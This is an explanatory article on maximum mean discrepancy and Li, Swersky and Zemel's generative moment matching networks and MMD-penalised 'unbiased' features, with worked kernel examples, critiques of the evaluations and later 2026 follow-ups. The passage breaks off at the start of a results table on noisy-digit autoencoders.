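# Richard Zemel's work on generative moment matching networks and unbiased features

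## What is maximum mean discrepancy, and how can a network be trained with it?

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between two sets of samples. It comes from work on the two-sample problem, which is to decide whether two distributions P and Q are the same, given a set of points from each. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2006) proposed two statistical tests based on MMD in *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample-Problem*. A typical use is to check whether two laboratories' measurements of the same tissue agree well enough to analyse together. MMD can also be a training objective. If a neural network generates one of the two sets, an optimiser can change the network's weights until the distance is small and the two sets appear to share a distribution.

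Yujia Li, Kevin Swersky and Richard Zemel, at the University of Toronto, wrote two papers based on this idea. In *Learning unbiased features*, a workshop paper of 17 December 2014, they mainly matched the features that a network computes for one group of examples to those it computes for another. In *Generative Moment Matching Networks*, posted in February 2015 and published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) later that year, they matched the images that a network generates to the images in a dataset. Baktashmotlagh and colleagues had already used MMD in 2013 to find features that carry over between domains, and Dziugaite, Roy and Ghahramani independently developed a very similar generator in 2015.

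### From average features to kernels

The crudest way to compare two sets of numbers is to compare their averages. MMD does this after first turning each point $x$ into a list of features $\phi(x)$. For $N$ points $x_i$ and $M$ points $y_j$, the two average lists are

$$\bar\phi_x = \frac{\phi(x_1)+\cdots+\phi(x_N)}{N}, \qquad \bar\phi_y = \frac{\phi(y_1)+\cdots+\phi(y_M)}{M}$$

and the squared distance between them is

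$$\text{MMD}^2 = \|\bar\phi_x - \bar\phi_y\|^2$$

If $\phi(x)$ is just $x$, only the means count. If the list also contains $x^2$, a difference in spread counts too. Expanding the square leaves nothing but products of pairs of feature lists, $\phi(x)^\top\phi(y)$. A kernel $k(x,y)$ is a function that scores how similar two points are, and for a suitable kernel that score equals such a product. Substituting it gives the form that both papers use:

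$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,i'} k(x_i,x_{i'}) + \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{j,j'} k(y_j,y_{j'}) - \frac{2}{NM}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j)$$

A kernel function measures how similar two points are. The squared maximum mean discrepancy between two sets of samples is the average similarity within the first set, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity across the two. If both sets came from the same distribution, a point is on average about as similar to the other set as to its own, and the terms nearly cancel. Computing the discrepancy takes one kernel evaluation per pair of points, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the sample size.

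Replacing the feature products with a kernel is called the kernel trick. For single numbers, the kernel $k(x,y) = (xy+1)^2 = 1 + 2xy + x^2y^2$ is the dot product of the lists $(1, \sqrt{2}\,x, x^2)$ and $(1, \sqrt{2}\,y, y^2)$, so evaluating it compares means and second moments without writing out the lists. This saves little work with three entries, but with infinitely many, the kernel is the only practical way to compute the sum.

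The Gaussian kernel is of that infinite kind, and both papers mainly use it. In the notation of the 2015 paper it is

$$k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-y)^2}{2\sigma}\right)$$

For images or feature vectors, the squared Euclidean distance replaces $(x-y)^2$. The kernel equals 1 when two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they separate. The bandwidth $\sigma$ fixes how far apart two points can be and still count as similar. To see which features are hiding inside, split the exponential into $e^{-x^2/2\sigma}\,e^{-y^2/2\sigma}\,e^{xy/\sigma}$ and expand the last factor as a power series. The features of $x$ turn out to be

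$$\phi_n(x) = e^{-x^2/2\sigma}\,\frac{x^n}{\sqrt{\sigma^n\, n!}}, \qquad n = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$$

Every power of $x$ appears, and the averages of those powers are the moments of a distribution (the mean, the mean square and so on). Li and colleagues therefore describe minimising MMD with this kernel as matching all moments. The description is a little loose, because a damping factor multiplies each power and the high powers get very small weights.

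A kernel can detect only the differences between distributions that its features keep. The review *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) explains that a linear kernel $k(x,y)=xy$ keeps only the mean, while the quadratic kernel above keeps the first two moments. The quadratic kernel therefore gives a distance of zero between two distributions with the same mean and variance, even if one has heavier tails. In *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2012), Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues proved that on a closed, bounded region, a sufficiently rich ("universal") kernel such as the Gaussian gives a population distance of zero only if the two distributions are equal. Fukumizu and colleagues had earlier shown the same for the Gaussian kernel on unbounded space.

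"Population" here means the value from unlimited samples. The estimate from finite samples approaches it at a rate of one over the square root of the sample size, and no test can be guaranteed to succeed at a fixed sample size. Gretton and colleagues show this by drawing $m^2$ points from P and letting Q pick uniformly among them. A sample of $m$ points from Q then has a better than 60% chance of containing no repeats, in which case it is a genuine sample from P. A generator that replayed a large enough stored dataset would pass in the same way, so a small distance on a modest sample does not prove that the generator has learned the distribution.

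### What the bandwidth does

Let set A be {0, 1} and set B be {0.5, 0.5}. Both have mean 0.5, so a linear kernel gives a distance of exactly 0. The quadratic kernel gives 0.0625, which is the squared difference between the mean squares, 0.5 and 0.25. With the Gaussian kernel, the within-A average is $(1 + e^{-1/2\sigma})/2$, the within-B average is 1, and every cross pair scores $e^{-1/8\sigma}$. So

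$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1 + e^{-1/2\sigma}}{2} + 1 - 2e^{-1/8\sigma}$$

For the same sets, this comes to about 0.93 at $\sigma = 0.1$, 0.038 at $\sigma = 1$ and 0.000005 at $\sigma = 100$. At the widest setting, all the points count as nearly identical, so the value is close to zero even though the sets differ.

The feature weights explain why. When $\sigma$ is large, a difference in means contributes in proportion to $1/\sigma$, but a difference in spread only in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$. At $\sigma = 100$, shifting a copy of A sideways by 0.5 would produce a squared distance of about 0.0025, roughly 500 times that produced by the difference in spread. The theorem about unequal distributions still holds, but it is of little practical help because a very wide Gaussian kernel behaves much like a linear one.

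The two-sample test makes this concrete. Read A as a fair coin that lands on 0 or 1, and B as a source that always returns 0.5; the three values above are then the population distances. Suppose an analyst draws 1,000 points from each and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. The simplest test of Gretton and colleagues declares the distributions different when the squared MMD exceeds about 0.024. The difference at $\sigma = 1$ clears that bar. At $\sigma = 100$ it falls short by a factor of about 5,000. (This particular test is conservative, and their better ones use a threshold fitted to the data, but a gap that size is hard to blame on the threshold.)

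A bandwidth that is too narrow also fails. As $\sigma$ approaches 0, the kernel value for every pair of distinct points approaches 0, so any two sets of distinct points appear equally far apart, no matter how close they are.

A common compromise, the median heuristic, sets the length scale to the median distance between points. Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2026) still list it as a standard choice in *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling*. They write $2\sigma^2$ in the denominator, where the 2015 generative paper has $2\sigma$. In the example, the median distance is 0.5, which corresponds to $\sigma = 0.25$ in the 2015 notation and a squared MMD of 0.35. Li and colleagues called the bandwidth crucial and its best setting an open problem. They avoided choosing a single bandwidth by adding several Gaussian kernels of different widths. In recent work on testing, Ribero,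 Schrab and Gretton also combine results over a range of bandwidths (*Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*).

### The gradient as attraction and repulsion

A Gaussian kernel is smooth, so the distance has a derivative with respect to every point in either set. Call the generated points $s_1, \ldots, s_M$ and the data points $d_1, \ldots, d_N$. For one generated point, Li and colleagues derive

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{MMD}^2}{\partial s_i} = \frac{2}{M^2\sigma}\sum_{j=1}^{M} k(s_i,s_j)(s_j - s_i) - \frac{2}{MN\sigma}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(s_i,d_j)(d_j - s_i)$$

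Training steps go against the gradient, which flips both signs. The sum over data then pulls $s_i$ towards each data point, and the sum over generated points pushes it away from the other generated points. Each force is the displacement times the similarity, so it grows with distance up to $\sqrt{\sigma}$ and then shrinks, leaving almost no pull from data points many bandwidths away.

Suppose the data are again {0, 1}, with generated points at 0.4 and 0.6 and $\sigma = 1$. The two data points together pull the point at 0.6 leftwards with strength 0.066, because at this bandwidth the more distant one at 0 pulls harder. The generated point at 0.4 pushes it rightwards with strength 0.098, so the net force is 0.032 towards the data point at 1. Without this repulsion, both generated points would move to the mean, 0.5. At $\sigma = 100$ the two forces almost cancel, leaving a net force of about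 0.0000036, roughly 9,000 times smaller. A bandwidth that hides a difference from a test therefore also leaves little signal for training.

If both generated points sit exactly at 0.5, all the forces cancel at every bandwidth and the gradient is zero, even though the distance is not. A zero gradient therefore doesn't guarantee a match. This equilibrium is unstable, because any slight separation between the points grows.

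The "maximum" in MMD comes from its original definition. Gretton and colleagues define the distance as the largest difference between a function's averages on the two sets, over all functions in a restricted, smooth class. The function that produces this largest difference is called the witness function. Its value at any location is proportional to the average similarity to the data minus the average similarity to the generated points, so it is high where data outnumber generated points and low where generated points crowd together. Following the gradient formula moves each generated point uphill on this function.

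Backpropagation (the chain rule, applied layer by layer) carries the gradient from the generated points to the network's weights. This requires no second network, unlike generative adversarial networks, where a classifier learns to tell samples from data while the generator learns to produce samples that it misclassifies. The 2014 feature experiments use the same method, except that both sets come from one network and training changes both. A network could minimise MMD alone by giving every example identical features, so the classification experiments use MMD only as a penalty, which the optimiser minimises together with the classification error.

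### Two meanings of "unbiased"

In *Learning unbiased features*, Li and colleagues call a representation biased when it is tied to "particular tasks, domains, or irrelevant underlying data dimensions". The word has a different meaning in statistics, where an estimator is unbiased if its average over repeated samples equals the true value. The formula that both Toronto papers use to estimate maximum mean discrepancy is biased in this statistical sense.

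The cause is that the within-set sums include each point's similarity to itself, which is always 1 for a Gaussian kernel. Suppose both sets hold $N$ points from the same distribution, and let $E[k]$ be the expected similarity of two independent points. Each within-set average then has expected value $1/N + (1 - 1/N)E[k]$, while the cross term subtracts $2E[k]$. What remains is

$$\frac{2}{N}\left(1 - E[k]\right)$$

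which is above zero although the true distance is zero. Gretton and colleagues give both this version and an unbiased one, which leaves out the self-similarities and divides by $N(N-1)$. The unbiased version can come out negative.

With very small sets the excess swamps everything. Two sets of two tosses of the 0-or-1 coin average 0.20 at $\sigma = 1$, five times the 0.038 that separates A from B. With 1,000 points per set it matters only when the bandwidth is badly wrong:

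| Bandwidth $\sigma$ | True squared distance, A against B | Average result for two samples of 1,000 from A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.00099 |
| 1 | 0.038 | 0.00039 |
| 100 | 0.0000047 | 0.0000050 |

The self-similarities don't contribute to the gradient in training, because each is a constant. The bias affects training only through the weight on the repulsion between generated points, which is $1/M^2$ instead of the unbiased $1/(M(M-1))$. Generated points therefore repel each other slightly too weakly and end up slightly too close together. Li and colleagues generated 1,000 points per training step in 2015, which makes the weight 0.1 per cent too small.

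## How does a generative moment matching network work, and how well did it do?

A generative moment matching network (GMMN) is a generator, a network that turns random numbers into a sample such as an image. Its only training objective is to minimize the MMD between its samples and the data. Li and colleagues tested it on two collections of small greyscale images, the MNIST handwritten digits (28 by 28 pixels) and the Toronto Face Database.

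The network takes a list of independent random numbers, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The list passes through four layers of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero, and then through a layer of sigmoid units, which map every output into the range from 0 to 1, the same range as rescaled pixel brightness. Because all the randomness is in the input, a single pass through the network produces one independent sample. Boltzmann machines, an older family of generative models, need a long chain of random updates to do this. However, the network provides no formula for the probability of a given image, which makes the results hard to measure.

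### The training loop

Each training step follows the MMD gradient for 1,000 random images from the dataset and 1,000 new images from the generator. Working in batches reduces the computation. Comparing every real image in a batch with every generated one takes a million kernel evaluations, whereas comparing all 55,000 MNIST training images with as many samples would take three billion.

Li and colleagues sum five or more Gaussian kernels with equal weights and simple bandwidths such as 1, 5 and 10. Adding kernels also adds their squared distances and their attractions and repulsions on each generated image. If two 784-pixel images differ by 0.3 in every pixel, their squared distance is about 71. At $\sigma = 1$ their similarity is about $5 \times 10^{-16}$, far too small to move a generated image, but at $\sigma = 10$ it is 0.03. The wide kernels therefore move the generated images early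 in training, and the narrow ones start to matter once a generated image is close to a real one.

Li and colleagues also found that training worked better on the MMD itself than on its square. The gradient of the square root is

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{MMD}}{\partial w} = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{\text{MMD}^2}}\;\frac{\partial\,\text{MMD}^2}{\partial w}$$

where $w$ stands for the network's weights. Near a match, the squared distance flattens out like the bottom of a parabola and its gradient fades. The extra factor compensates: it is 5 when the squared distance is 0.01, and 50 when it is 0.0001. The statistically biased estimate turns out to be convenient here. It is never negative, so the root always exists, and its small excess limits how large the factor gets.

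### One objective instead of two players

The generator has the same architecture as the one in a generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced in 2014. Only the training differs. In a GAN, the generator competes with a classifier, the discriminator $D$, which outputs the probability that an image is real. With $x$ for a real image and $G(h)$ for an image generated from the random input $h$, the two networks pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

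$$\min_G \max_D \; E[\log D(x)] + E[\log(1 - D(G(h)))]$$

This is a minimax problem, and training has to alternate between the two networks on a carefully chosen schedule. Goodfellow and colleagues took two discriminator steps for every generator step. With too few discriminator steps, the discriminator lags behind the generator, and with too many it can overfit.

For a fixed kernel, the maximisation inside MMD has an exact solution, so the GMMN needs no schedule for alternating generator and discriminator updates. Training minimises a single loss. The drawback is that a fixed Gaussian kernel on pixels measures the same similarity throughout training, whereas a discriminator can learn to detect new kinds of fault as the generator improves.

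Dziugaite, Roy and Ghahramani (2015), in *Training generative neural networks via Maximum Mean Discrepancy optimization*, described their independent version of the method as replacing the discriminator with a statistical test. Their "MMD nets" differ in the details, using three hidden layers of sigmoid units, batches of 500, and the unbiased estimate of the squared distance. They also proved a bound on the error from training on a finite sample. The generator that minimises the MMD on a sample comes close to the best that its architecture allows on the full distribution. The gap shrinks with one over the square root of the sample size if the family of generators is simple enough, and more slowly otherwise.

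### Generating codes instead of pixels

The better-performing version, GMMN+AE, combines the generator with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a short code and reconstructs the input from it. Li and colleagues first train the autoencoder, one layer at a time and then all layers together, with dropout (randomly switching off units) in the encoder. They then freeze its weights and encode every training image to get a set of real codes. Next they train a GMMN to generate codes, using the MMD between generated and real codes as the loss. To produce an image, they generate a code and pass it through the decoder. The autoencoder also uses sigmoid units, so real and generated codes both lie between 0 and 1.

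The main argument for using codes instead of images is that they can have far fewer dimensions, and a reliable MMD estimate needs more data as the number of dimensions grows. The earlier pair of 784-pixel images, which had practically no similarity, shows part of the reason. In a code of 32 numbers (a size picked for illustration), a difference of 0.3 in every entry gives a squared distance of 2.9 and a similarity of 0.24 at $\sigma = 1$. With pixels, most pairs of images are far apart, so the kernel averages change little as the generator improves.

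Li and colleagues give two further reasons. One entry of a code can represent a complex change in the image, such as a different pose, that affects many pixels. The decoder also tends to turn a slightly wrong code into a plausible image, so it corrects some of the generator's errors.

### The scores, and what real images score

With no formula for the probability of an image, Li and colleagues used a Parzen window estimate, the usual substitute at the time. They generated $n = 10{,}000$ samples $s_i$, placed a small Gaussian on each, and computed the average log density of the test images $x$ under the mixture:

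$$\log \hat p(x) = \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{N}(x;\, s_i,\, b^2 I)\right)$$

They chose the width $b$ using separate validation images. By this measure, GMMN+AE scored highest on both datasets. On MNIST it scored 282, against 225 for the GAN and 147 for the plain GMMN. On faces it scored 2204, against 2057 for the GAN and 2085 for the plain GMMN, although those last two scores differ by only about the reported margins (±26 and ±25).

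As a simple check, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, scored real MNIST training images as if a model had generated them, and the images got 243. They also grouped the training images into 10,000 clusters with the k-means algorithm and used the cluster averages as samples, which got 313.

| Samples from | MNIST | Toronto faces | Reported by |
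|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked contractive autoencoder | 121 | 2110 | Li and colleagues |
| Deep belief network | 138 | 1909 | Li and colleagues |
| GMMN | 147 | 2085 | Li and colleagues |
| Deep generative stochastic network | 214 | 1890 | Li and colleagues |
| GAN | 225 | 2057 | Li and colleagues |
| Real training images | 243 | – | Theis and colleagues |
| GMMN+AE | 282 | 2204 | Li and colleagues |
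| k-means cluster averages | 313 | – | Theis and colleagues |
| MMD nets | 315 | 2283 | Dziugaite and colleagues |

No model can produce better MNIST samples than MNIST itself, so a score of 282 cannot show that GMMN+AE is the better model. The k-means result casts even more doubt on the measure, because that "model" can only output 10,000 fixed pictures and its true log-likelihood on new digits is minus infinity. A likely explanation is that samples score higher when they lie close to unseen test images, and an average of several similar digits lies closer to a new digit than another real digit does, because averaging cancels out the quirks of individual handwriting. A decoder that smooths away noise may raise the score in the same way, which could account for some of the jump from 147 to 282.

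The comparison also favoured the MMD models in two other respects. Li and colleagues tuned the layer sizes, learning rate, momentum and dropout to maximise this very score on the validation images. And as Dziugaite and colleagues point out, the training objective is itself close to the test. If one places a Gaussian of width $b$ on every real point and on every generated point, giving density estimates $\hat p$ and $\hat q$, then

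$$\int (\hat p(x) - \hat q(x))^2\,dx \;\propto\; \text{MMD}^2 \quad\text{with}\quad k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{4b^2}\right)$$

Minimising MMD with a Gaussian kernel therefore brings two Parzen-style estimates together. GAN training has no such link to the score.

Dziugaite and colleagues acknowledged that their digits had obvious artefacts despite the highest score in the table, and they took this as a sign that the measure was inadequate. Their score of 315 is also 168 above the plain GMMN's 147, although the two methods are nearly the same. That gap is wider than the spread among the six models that Li and colleagues compared, so training details can apparently change the score more than the choice of model does.

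The remaining evidence from 2015 is visual. Li and colleagues judged the GMMN+AE samples the most appealing of the samples their models produced. When they moved in a straight line between random inputs, the generated faces changed mostly smoothly in pose, expression, lighting and facial hair. They also showed each sample beside the training image with the nearest pixel values, and the samples were not copies. This check is weak because Theis and colleagues found that shifting a photograph by only two pixels can change which training image is nearest, so a generator that stored slightly shifted training images could pass.

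Theis and colleagues also tested the MMD objective on a toy problem, fitting a single round Gaussian to data with several clusters. They used a mixture of bandwidths, as in the GMMN. The fitted Gaussian covered one cluster and missed the rest, whereas maximum likelihood spread it over all the clusters and the empty space between them. A generator that is too simple for its data may therefore produce plausible samples when trained with MMD but miss whole categories, which a reader would not easily notice from a page of good samples.

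### From fixed kernels to pretrained features

In *MMD GAN*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2017) replaced the fixed Gaussian kernel with one that a second network learns by maximising the MMD while the generator minimises it. With smaller batches, this gave results comparable to those of other GANs on colour-image datasets where the GMMN had failed, but it brought back the minimax problem.

Dziugaite and colleagues had suggested another solution in 2015, a kernel designed for images, such as one that small shifts do not affect. Several groups did something similar in 2026. They kept a simple kernel but applied it to the features that a pretrained image encoder computes, and they worked on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. GMMN+AE also matched codes, but its generator produced the codes themselves. The 2026 methods use the encoder only to compare images during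 training.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Modeling via Drifting*, move each generated sample $x$ along a field of attraction to data points $d_j$ and repulsion from other generated points $s_j$:

$$V(x) = \frac{\sum_j k(x,d_j)(d_j - x)}{\sum_j k(x,d_j)} - \frac{\sum_j k(x,s_j)(s_j - x)}{\sum_j k(x,s_j)}$$

Without the two denominators, and with a Gaussian kernel, this would be the MMD force up to a constant. The denominators matter for samples far from the data, where the plain MMD attraction is close to zero. With them, the attraction is the full step from the sample to a weighted average of the data, however small the individual similarities are.

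The resulting Drifting Models generate an image in one pass and reach a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 1.54. FID compares the means and covariances of a pretrained classifier's features on real and generated images, and lower is better. To see how much each change helped, Deng and colleagues added them one at a time to their own reimplementation of GMMN+AE, using a smaller model and shorter training. The reimplementation failed, with an FID of 214.6. Measuring the same force on encoder features at several scales lowered the FID to 18.61. Rescaling the forces and adding guidance (extra repulsion from real images of random classes) lowered it to 10.72, and adding the denominators lowered it to 8.46.

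The features produced by far the largest gain, and Deng and colleagues could not get their method to work on ImageNet without an encoder. However, the test puts the old method at some disadvantage, because these runs compared 64 generated images with 64 real ones per class, while the 2015 experiments used 1,000 of each.

In *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (July 2026), Feng, Li and colleagues focus mainly on sample size. They argue that MMD was "never too weak, only badly estimated", and they count a good feature space as part of a good estimate. Their method uses MMD itself, with a Gaussian kernel, and computes its two forces differently. Each step generates a fresh batch of 5,120 images and computes the repulsion among them exactly. The attraction comes from a fixed summary of all 1.28 million training images.

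The summary works because MMD is a distance between two average feature lists. The average for the real data never changes, so it only has to be computed once, provided that the list is finite. Feng and colleagues replace the Gaussian kernel's infinite list with 4,096 numbers, based on an image's similarity to 4,096 landmark points in the data. Li and colleagues had proposed a version of this in 2015, using random features instead of landmarks, to compute the data statistics once and get steadier gradients.

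Batch size made a clear difference. Feng and colleagues trained the generator to match the features of one encoder (DINOv2), giving each batch size the same training time. They measured the distance between generated and real images, scaled so that fresh real images score 1. The generator started at 1.93. Batches of 512 worsened the score to 2.07, while batches of 5,120 improved it to 1.25 and batches of 10,240 improved it to 1.29.

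But a good score on one encoder did not guarantee good images, because an MMD on encoder features only measures differences that the encoder preserves. In a longer run on DINOv2 features alone, the score fell to 1.01, almost the level of real data. Generated images of lizards became hard to tell from photographs, but generated typewriters still had implausible key layouts.

Feng and colleagues therefore train on ten encoders at once and give more weight to those on which the generator is still furthest from real data. They evaluate the generator with a different distance, sliced Wasserstein, averaged over fourteen encoders. It scores 1.30 on ImageNet, against 1 for real data and 2.05 for the best earlier one-step model. On the four encoders not used in training, the improvement is smaller, from 1.98 to 1.54, so some of the overall gain is probably specific to the training encoders.

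The method starts from the trained generator that scored 2.05. The score of 1.30 therefore shows that MMD can improve a strong image generator, but it does not show whether MMD could train one from random weights, as the GMMN did on digits.

Park, Kim and colleagues come closer to answering that in *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (October 2026). Their Priming Models first learn to remove noise from images, which leaves them poor at generating images from pure noise. They then train on a loss that compares distributions of encoder features. This loss is optimal transport, the least total cost of moving one set of points onto the other, rather than MMD. The best model reaches an FID of 1.19 in one step.

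Park and colleagues tried an MMD-type loss on their smaller model, where it reached an FID of 1.85, against 1.38 for optimal transport. So MMD can also turn a denoiser into a generator, though less well by this measure. On an average over five encoders, instead of the one FID uses, the two losses scored almost the same, at 11.22 for MMD and 11.23 for optimal transport. Feng and colleagues found that MMD did better than sliced Wasserstein, a relative of optimal transport that takes less compute, when they trained the same generator on each for 100 steps.

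## What did "Learning unbiased features" test?

In the feature experiments of their 2014 workshop paper, Li and colleagues try to remove bias in the form of information about a review's product category, the direction of the light in a photograph, or noise in an image. None of the experiments uses a protected attribute such as sex, age or race. They wrote the paper for a workshop on transfer learning and aimed to learn features that still work when the data change.

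### The penalty for two groups and for several

The experiments on features all minimise a loss of the same form:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\text{MMD}^2(H_A, H_B)$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the prediction error or, for an autoencoder, the reconstruction error. $H_A$ and $H_B$ are the outputs of one hidden layer for examples from groups A and B, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty depends on which group an example belongs to but not on its label. This suits domain adaptation, where only the source domain has labelled examples. The task loss then uses only source examples, while the penalty uses examples from both domains.

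Three months earlier, *Domain Adaptive Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (Ghifary, Kleijn and Zhang, 2014) had used essentially this objective to train a network to recognise objects in photographs from different sources. The basic method was therefore not new in December 2014, and the workshop paper's contribution lies more in its other uses of MMD.

One of these uses needed a penalty for more than two groups. Li and colleagues compare each group's average features with the average over all examples:

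$$\sum_{s=1}^{S}\|\bar\phi_s-\bar\phi\|^2$$

Here $\bar\phi_s$ is the average feature list of the hidden-layer outputs in group $s$, $\bar\phi$ is the average over all examples, and $S$ is the number of groups. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, later objected that MMD compares only two distributions at a time, so the number of terms grows with the square of the number of groups. Comparing each group with the overall average avoids this, so five groups need five terms instead of ten. If the groups are equally large, the sum equals the total over all pairs divided by $S$, so nothing is lost. The objection still applies to an attribute without a fixed list of values, such as the exact angle of a lamp.

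### Product reviews

The first experiment uses Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods, with 2,000 reviews from each category. The goal is to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Training on one category and testing on another gives twelve tasks. They are hard because reviewers use different words to praise a novel than to praise a blender.

For each task, the network trained on 1,500 labelled source reviews and 1,500 unlabelled target reviews. Another 100 source reviews determined when to stop training, and 400 target reviews formed the test set. Li and colleagues repeated this over ten random splits. The inputs were counts of words and two-word phrases, weighted by TF-IDF to favour those that are rare in the collection. The network had two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, with a Gaussian-kernel penalty on the second.

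The baselines were the same network without the penalty, two support vector machines (SVMs, a standard type of classifier) and Transfer Component Analysis (TCA), an older method that uses MMD to find a subspace in which the domains look alike. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent and, for the MMD network only, the standard deviation over splits.

| Trained on → tested on | Best of the SVMs and TCA | Network without penalty | Network with MMD |
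|---|---|---|---|
| DVDs → books | 78.3 | 76.6 | 78.5 ± 1.5 |
| Electronics → books | 71.8 | 70.0 | 73.7 ± 2.0 |
| Kitchen → books | 73.2 | 72.8 | 75.7 ± 2.3 |
| Books → DVDs | 79.1 | 78.3 | 79.2 ± 1.7 |
| Electronics → DVDs | 72.5 | 71.7 | 75.3 ± 2.1 |
| Kitchen → DVDs | 73.6 | 72.7 | 75.0 ± 1.0 |
| Books → electronics | 72.8 | 70.1 | 76.8 ± 2.0 |
| DVDs → electronics | 76.3 | 72.8 | 79.1 ± 1.6 |
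| Kitchen → electronics | 82.7 | 82.3 | 83.9 ± 1.0 |
| Books → kitchen | 76.8 | 74.1 | 78.3 ± 1.4 |
| DVDs → kitchen | 77.0 | 75.8 | 78.6 ± 2.6 |
| Electronics → kitchen | 84.5 | 84.0 | 85.2 ± 1.1 |

The MMD network has the highest mean on all twelve tasks. It scores 0.9 to 6.7 points above the plain network, or 3.2 on average. But the plain network is a weak baseline, since it scores below a linear SVM on every task. The MMD network's average lead over the best of the other baselines is 1.7 points, and on five tasks that lead is smaller than the MMD network's own standard deviation.

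Li and colleagues' tuning also favours the MMD network. They tuned each method to maximise its average accuracy on the target domain, which requires the target labels that the task assumes are missing. They fixed the learning rate, momentum, weight decay and dropout in advance, which left little to tune in the plain network, while the MMD network still had its kernel bandwidth and penalty weight. With a penalty weight near zero, the MMD network is practically the plain network, so a search that included small weights was unlikely to leave it with a lower average accuracy. Its twelve wins out of twelve are therefore weaker evidence than the size of its gains.

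This kind of tuning was common. According to *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022), most papers on domain adaptation selected their models with target labels. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*. They trained over 80,000 models for eleven medical-imaging scenarios, using ten adaptation methods including MMD. The models they picked with target labels beat the best label-free choices by 6.4 points on average.

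In one scenario, detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, the MMD network reached 88.0% and a network without adaptation reached 88.2% when both were chosen using target labels. Eight label-free selection rules picked MMD networks that scored from 58.1% to 84.2%. The inflation in the 2014 results is probably smaller, because Li and colleagues tuned only a few settings and averaged over ten splits. Still, a gain of 3.2 points is small enough for the selection method to matter.

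A later benchmark on different Amazon reviews is also discouraging. In *SKADA-Bench*, Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) chose settings without target labels and found that none of 20 adaptation methods beat the 70% scored by a classifier trained only on the source. TCA scored 61%. However, training on labelled target reviews gave only 73%, so there was little room for improvement. The benchmark also did not test a neural network with an MMD penalty on these reviews.

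### Faces under different lighting

The second experiment uses the Extended Yale B dataset, photographs of 38 people lit from many directions. Li and colleagues sorted the images into five groups by lighting direction: upper right, lower right, lower left, upper left and front. They took one image per person from each group, for 190 training images, and tested on the remaining 2,000 or so. The network had to identify the person. It had hidden layers of 256 and 128 units, and the penalty for differences among the five groups was applied to the second layer.

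Without the penalty, the network identified every training image correctly but only 72% of the test images. A penalty with a linear kernel raised test accuracy to 78%, and one with a Gaussian kernel raised it to about 82%.

Removing information about lighting improves the classifier. Lighting can't identify a person here, because each person appears exactly once in each lighting group. With only five images per person, a network can fit the training set partly by memorising shadows, which then causes errors on new photographs. Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Adversarial Invariance*, describe this as overfitting to a nuisance factor.

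A simplified case shows why the penalty can remove lighting and leave identity alone. Suppose the features of person $p$ under lighting $s$ are the sum of a part for the person and a part for the light, $h_{p,s} = u_p + v_s$. Every group contains the same 38 people, so the average of $u_p$ is the same in each group and cancels. With a linear kernel, what remains of the penalty is

$$\sum_{s=1}^{5}\|v_s-\bar v\|^2$$

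where $\bar v$ is the average of the five lighting parts. Only lighting contributes. Real features are not so neatly additive. Strong side light, for example, may hide half of each face and make people look more alike, which changes the spread of the features as well as their mean. A Gaussian kernel can detect such a change and a linear one cannot, which may explain the extra four points.

The cancellation depends on the balanced design. If each lighting group contained different people, the averages of $u_p$ would differ too, and the penalty would also push the network to discard identity. Similarly, Xie and colleagues note that when the unwanted factor is independent of the label, a model can remove it and still predict well, which they call a "win-win equilibrium". When the two are related, as age and savings may be, removing the factor can reduce accuracy.

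The score of 82% is probably too high, because Li and colleagues used no validation set and reported the best result on the test set, "to see where the limits of different models are". The standard error for a test set of 2,000 images is only about 0.9 points, so chance variation in the test set is unlikely to explain a ten-point gain. But the paper doesn't report repeated training runs or how many settings were tried, so the size of the inflation is unknown.

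The baseline is weak here too. In *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015) found that logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, reached 78% on the raw pixels. This is six points better than the plain network and equal to the network with the linear-kernel penalty. The best MMD result is about four points better than logistic regression.

Li and colleagues also plotted the hidden features of the training images, and photographs of the same person under very different lighting appeared close together. They point out that the penalty does not use identity. But the classification loss does, so some of this grouping would be expected without the penalty. Training a classifier to predict the lighting from the features would be a more direct test, but the paper does not report one for this experiment.

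Later methods did better with the same 190 training images. Jaiswal and colleagues list identity scores of 89% for the adversarial network of Xie and colleagues and 95% for their own method, which needs no lighting labels. They did run the direct test on their features, and the classifier predicted the lighting group correctly 24% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance. The comparison of identity scores is approximate because Xie and colleagues describe a test set of 1,096 images instead of about 2,000.

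### Noisy digits

The third experiment measures how much unwanted information remains. Li and colleagues trained several autoencoders on 10,000 MNIST digits, each with one hidden layer of 100 units. They made noisy copies of the images by setting random pixels to zero. The MMD penalty compared the codes of clean and noisy images. After training, they used an SVM to classify test images as clean or noisy from their codes alone. With equal numbers of each, guessing would give 50% accuracy, and lower accuracy means the codes reveal less about the noise.

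| Autoencoder | SVM accuracy at detecting noise |
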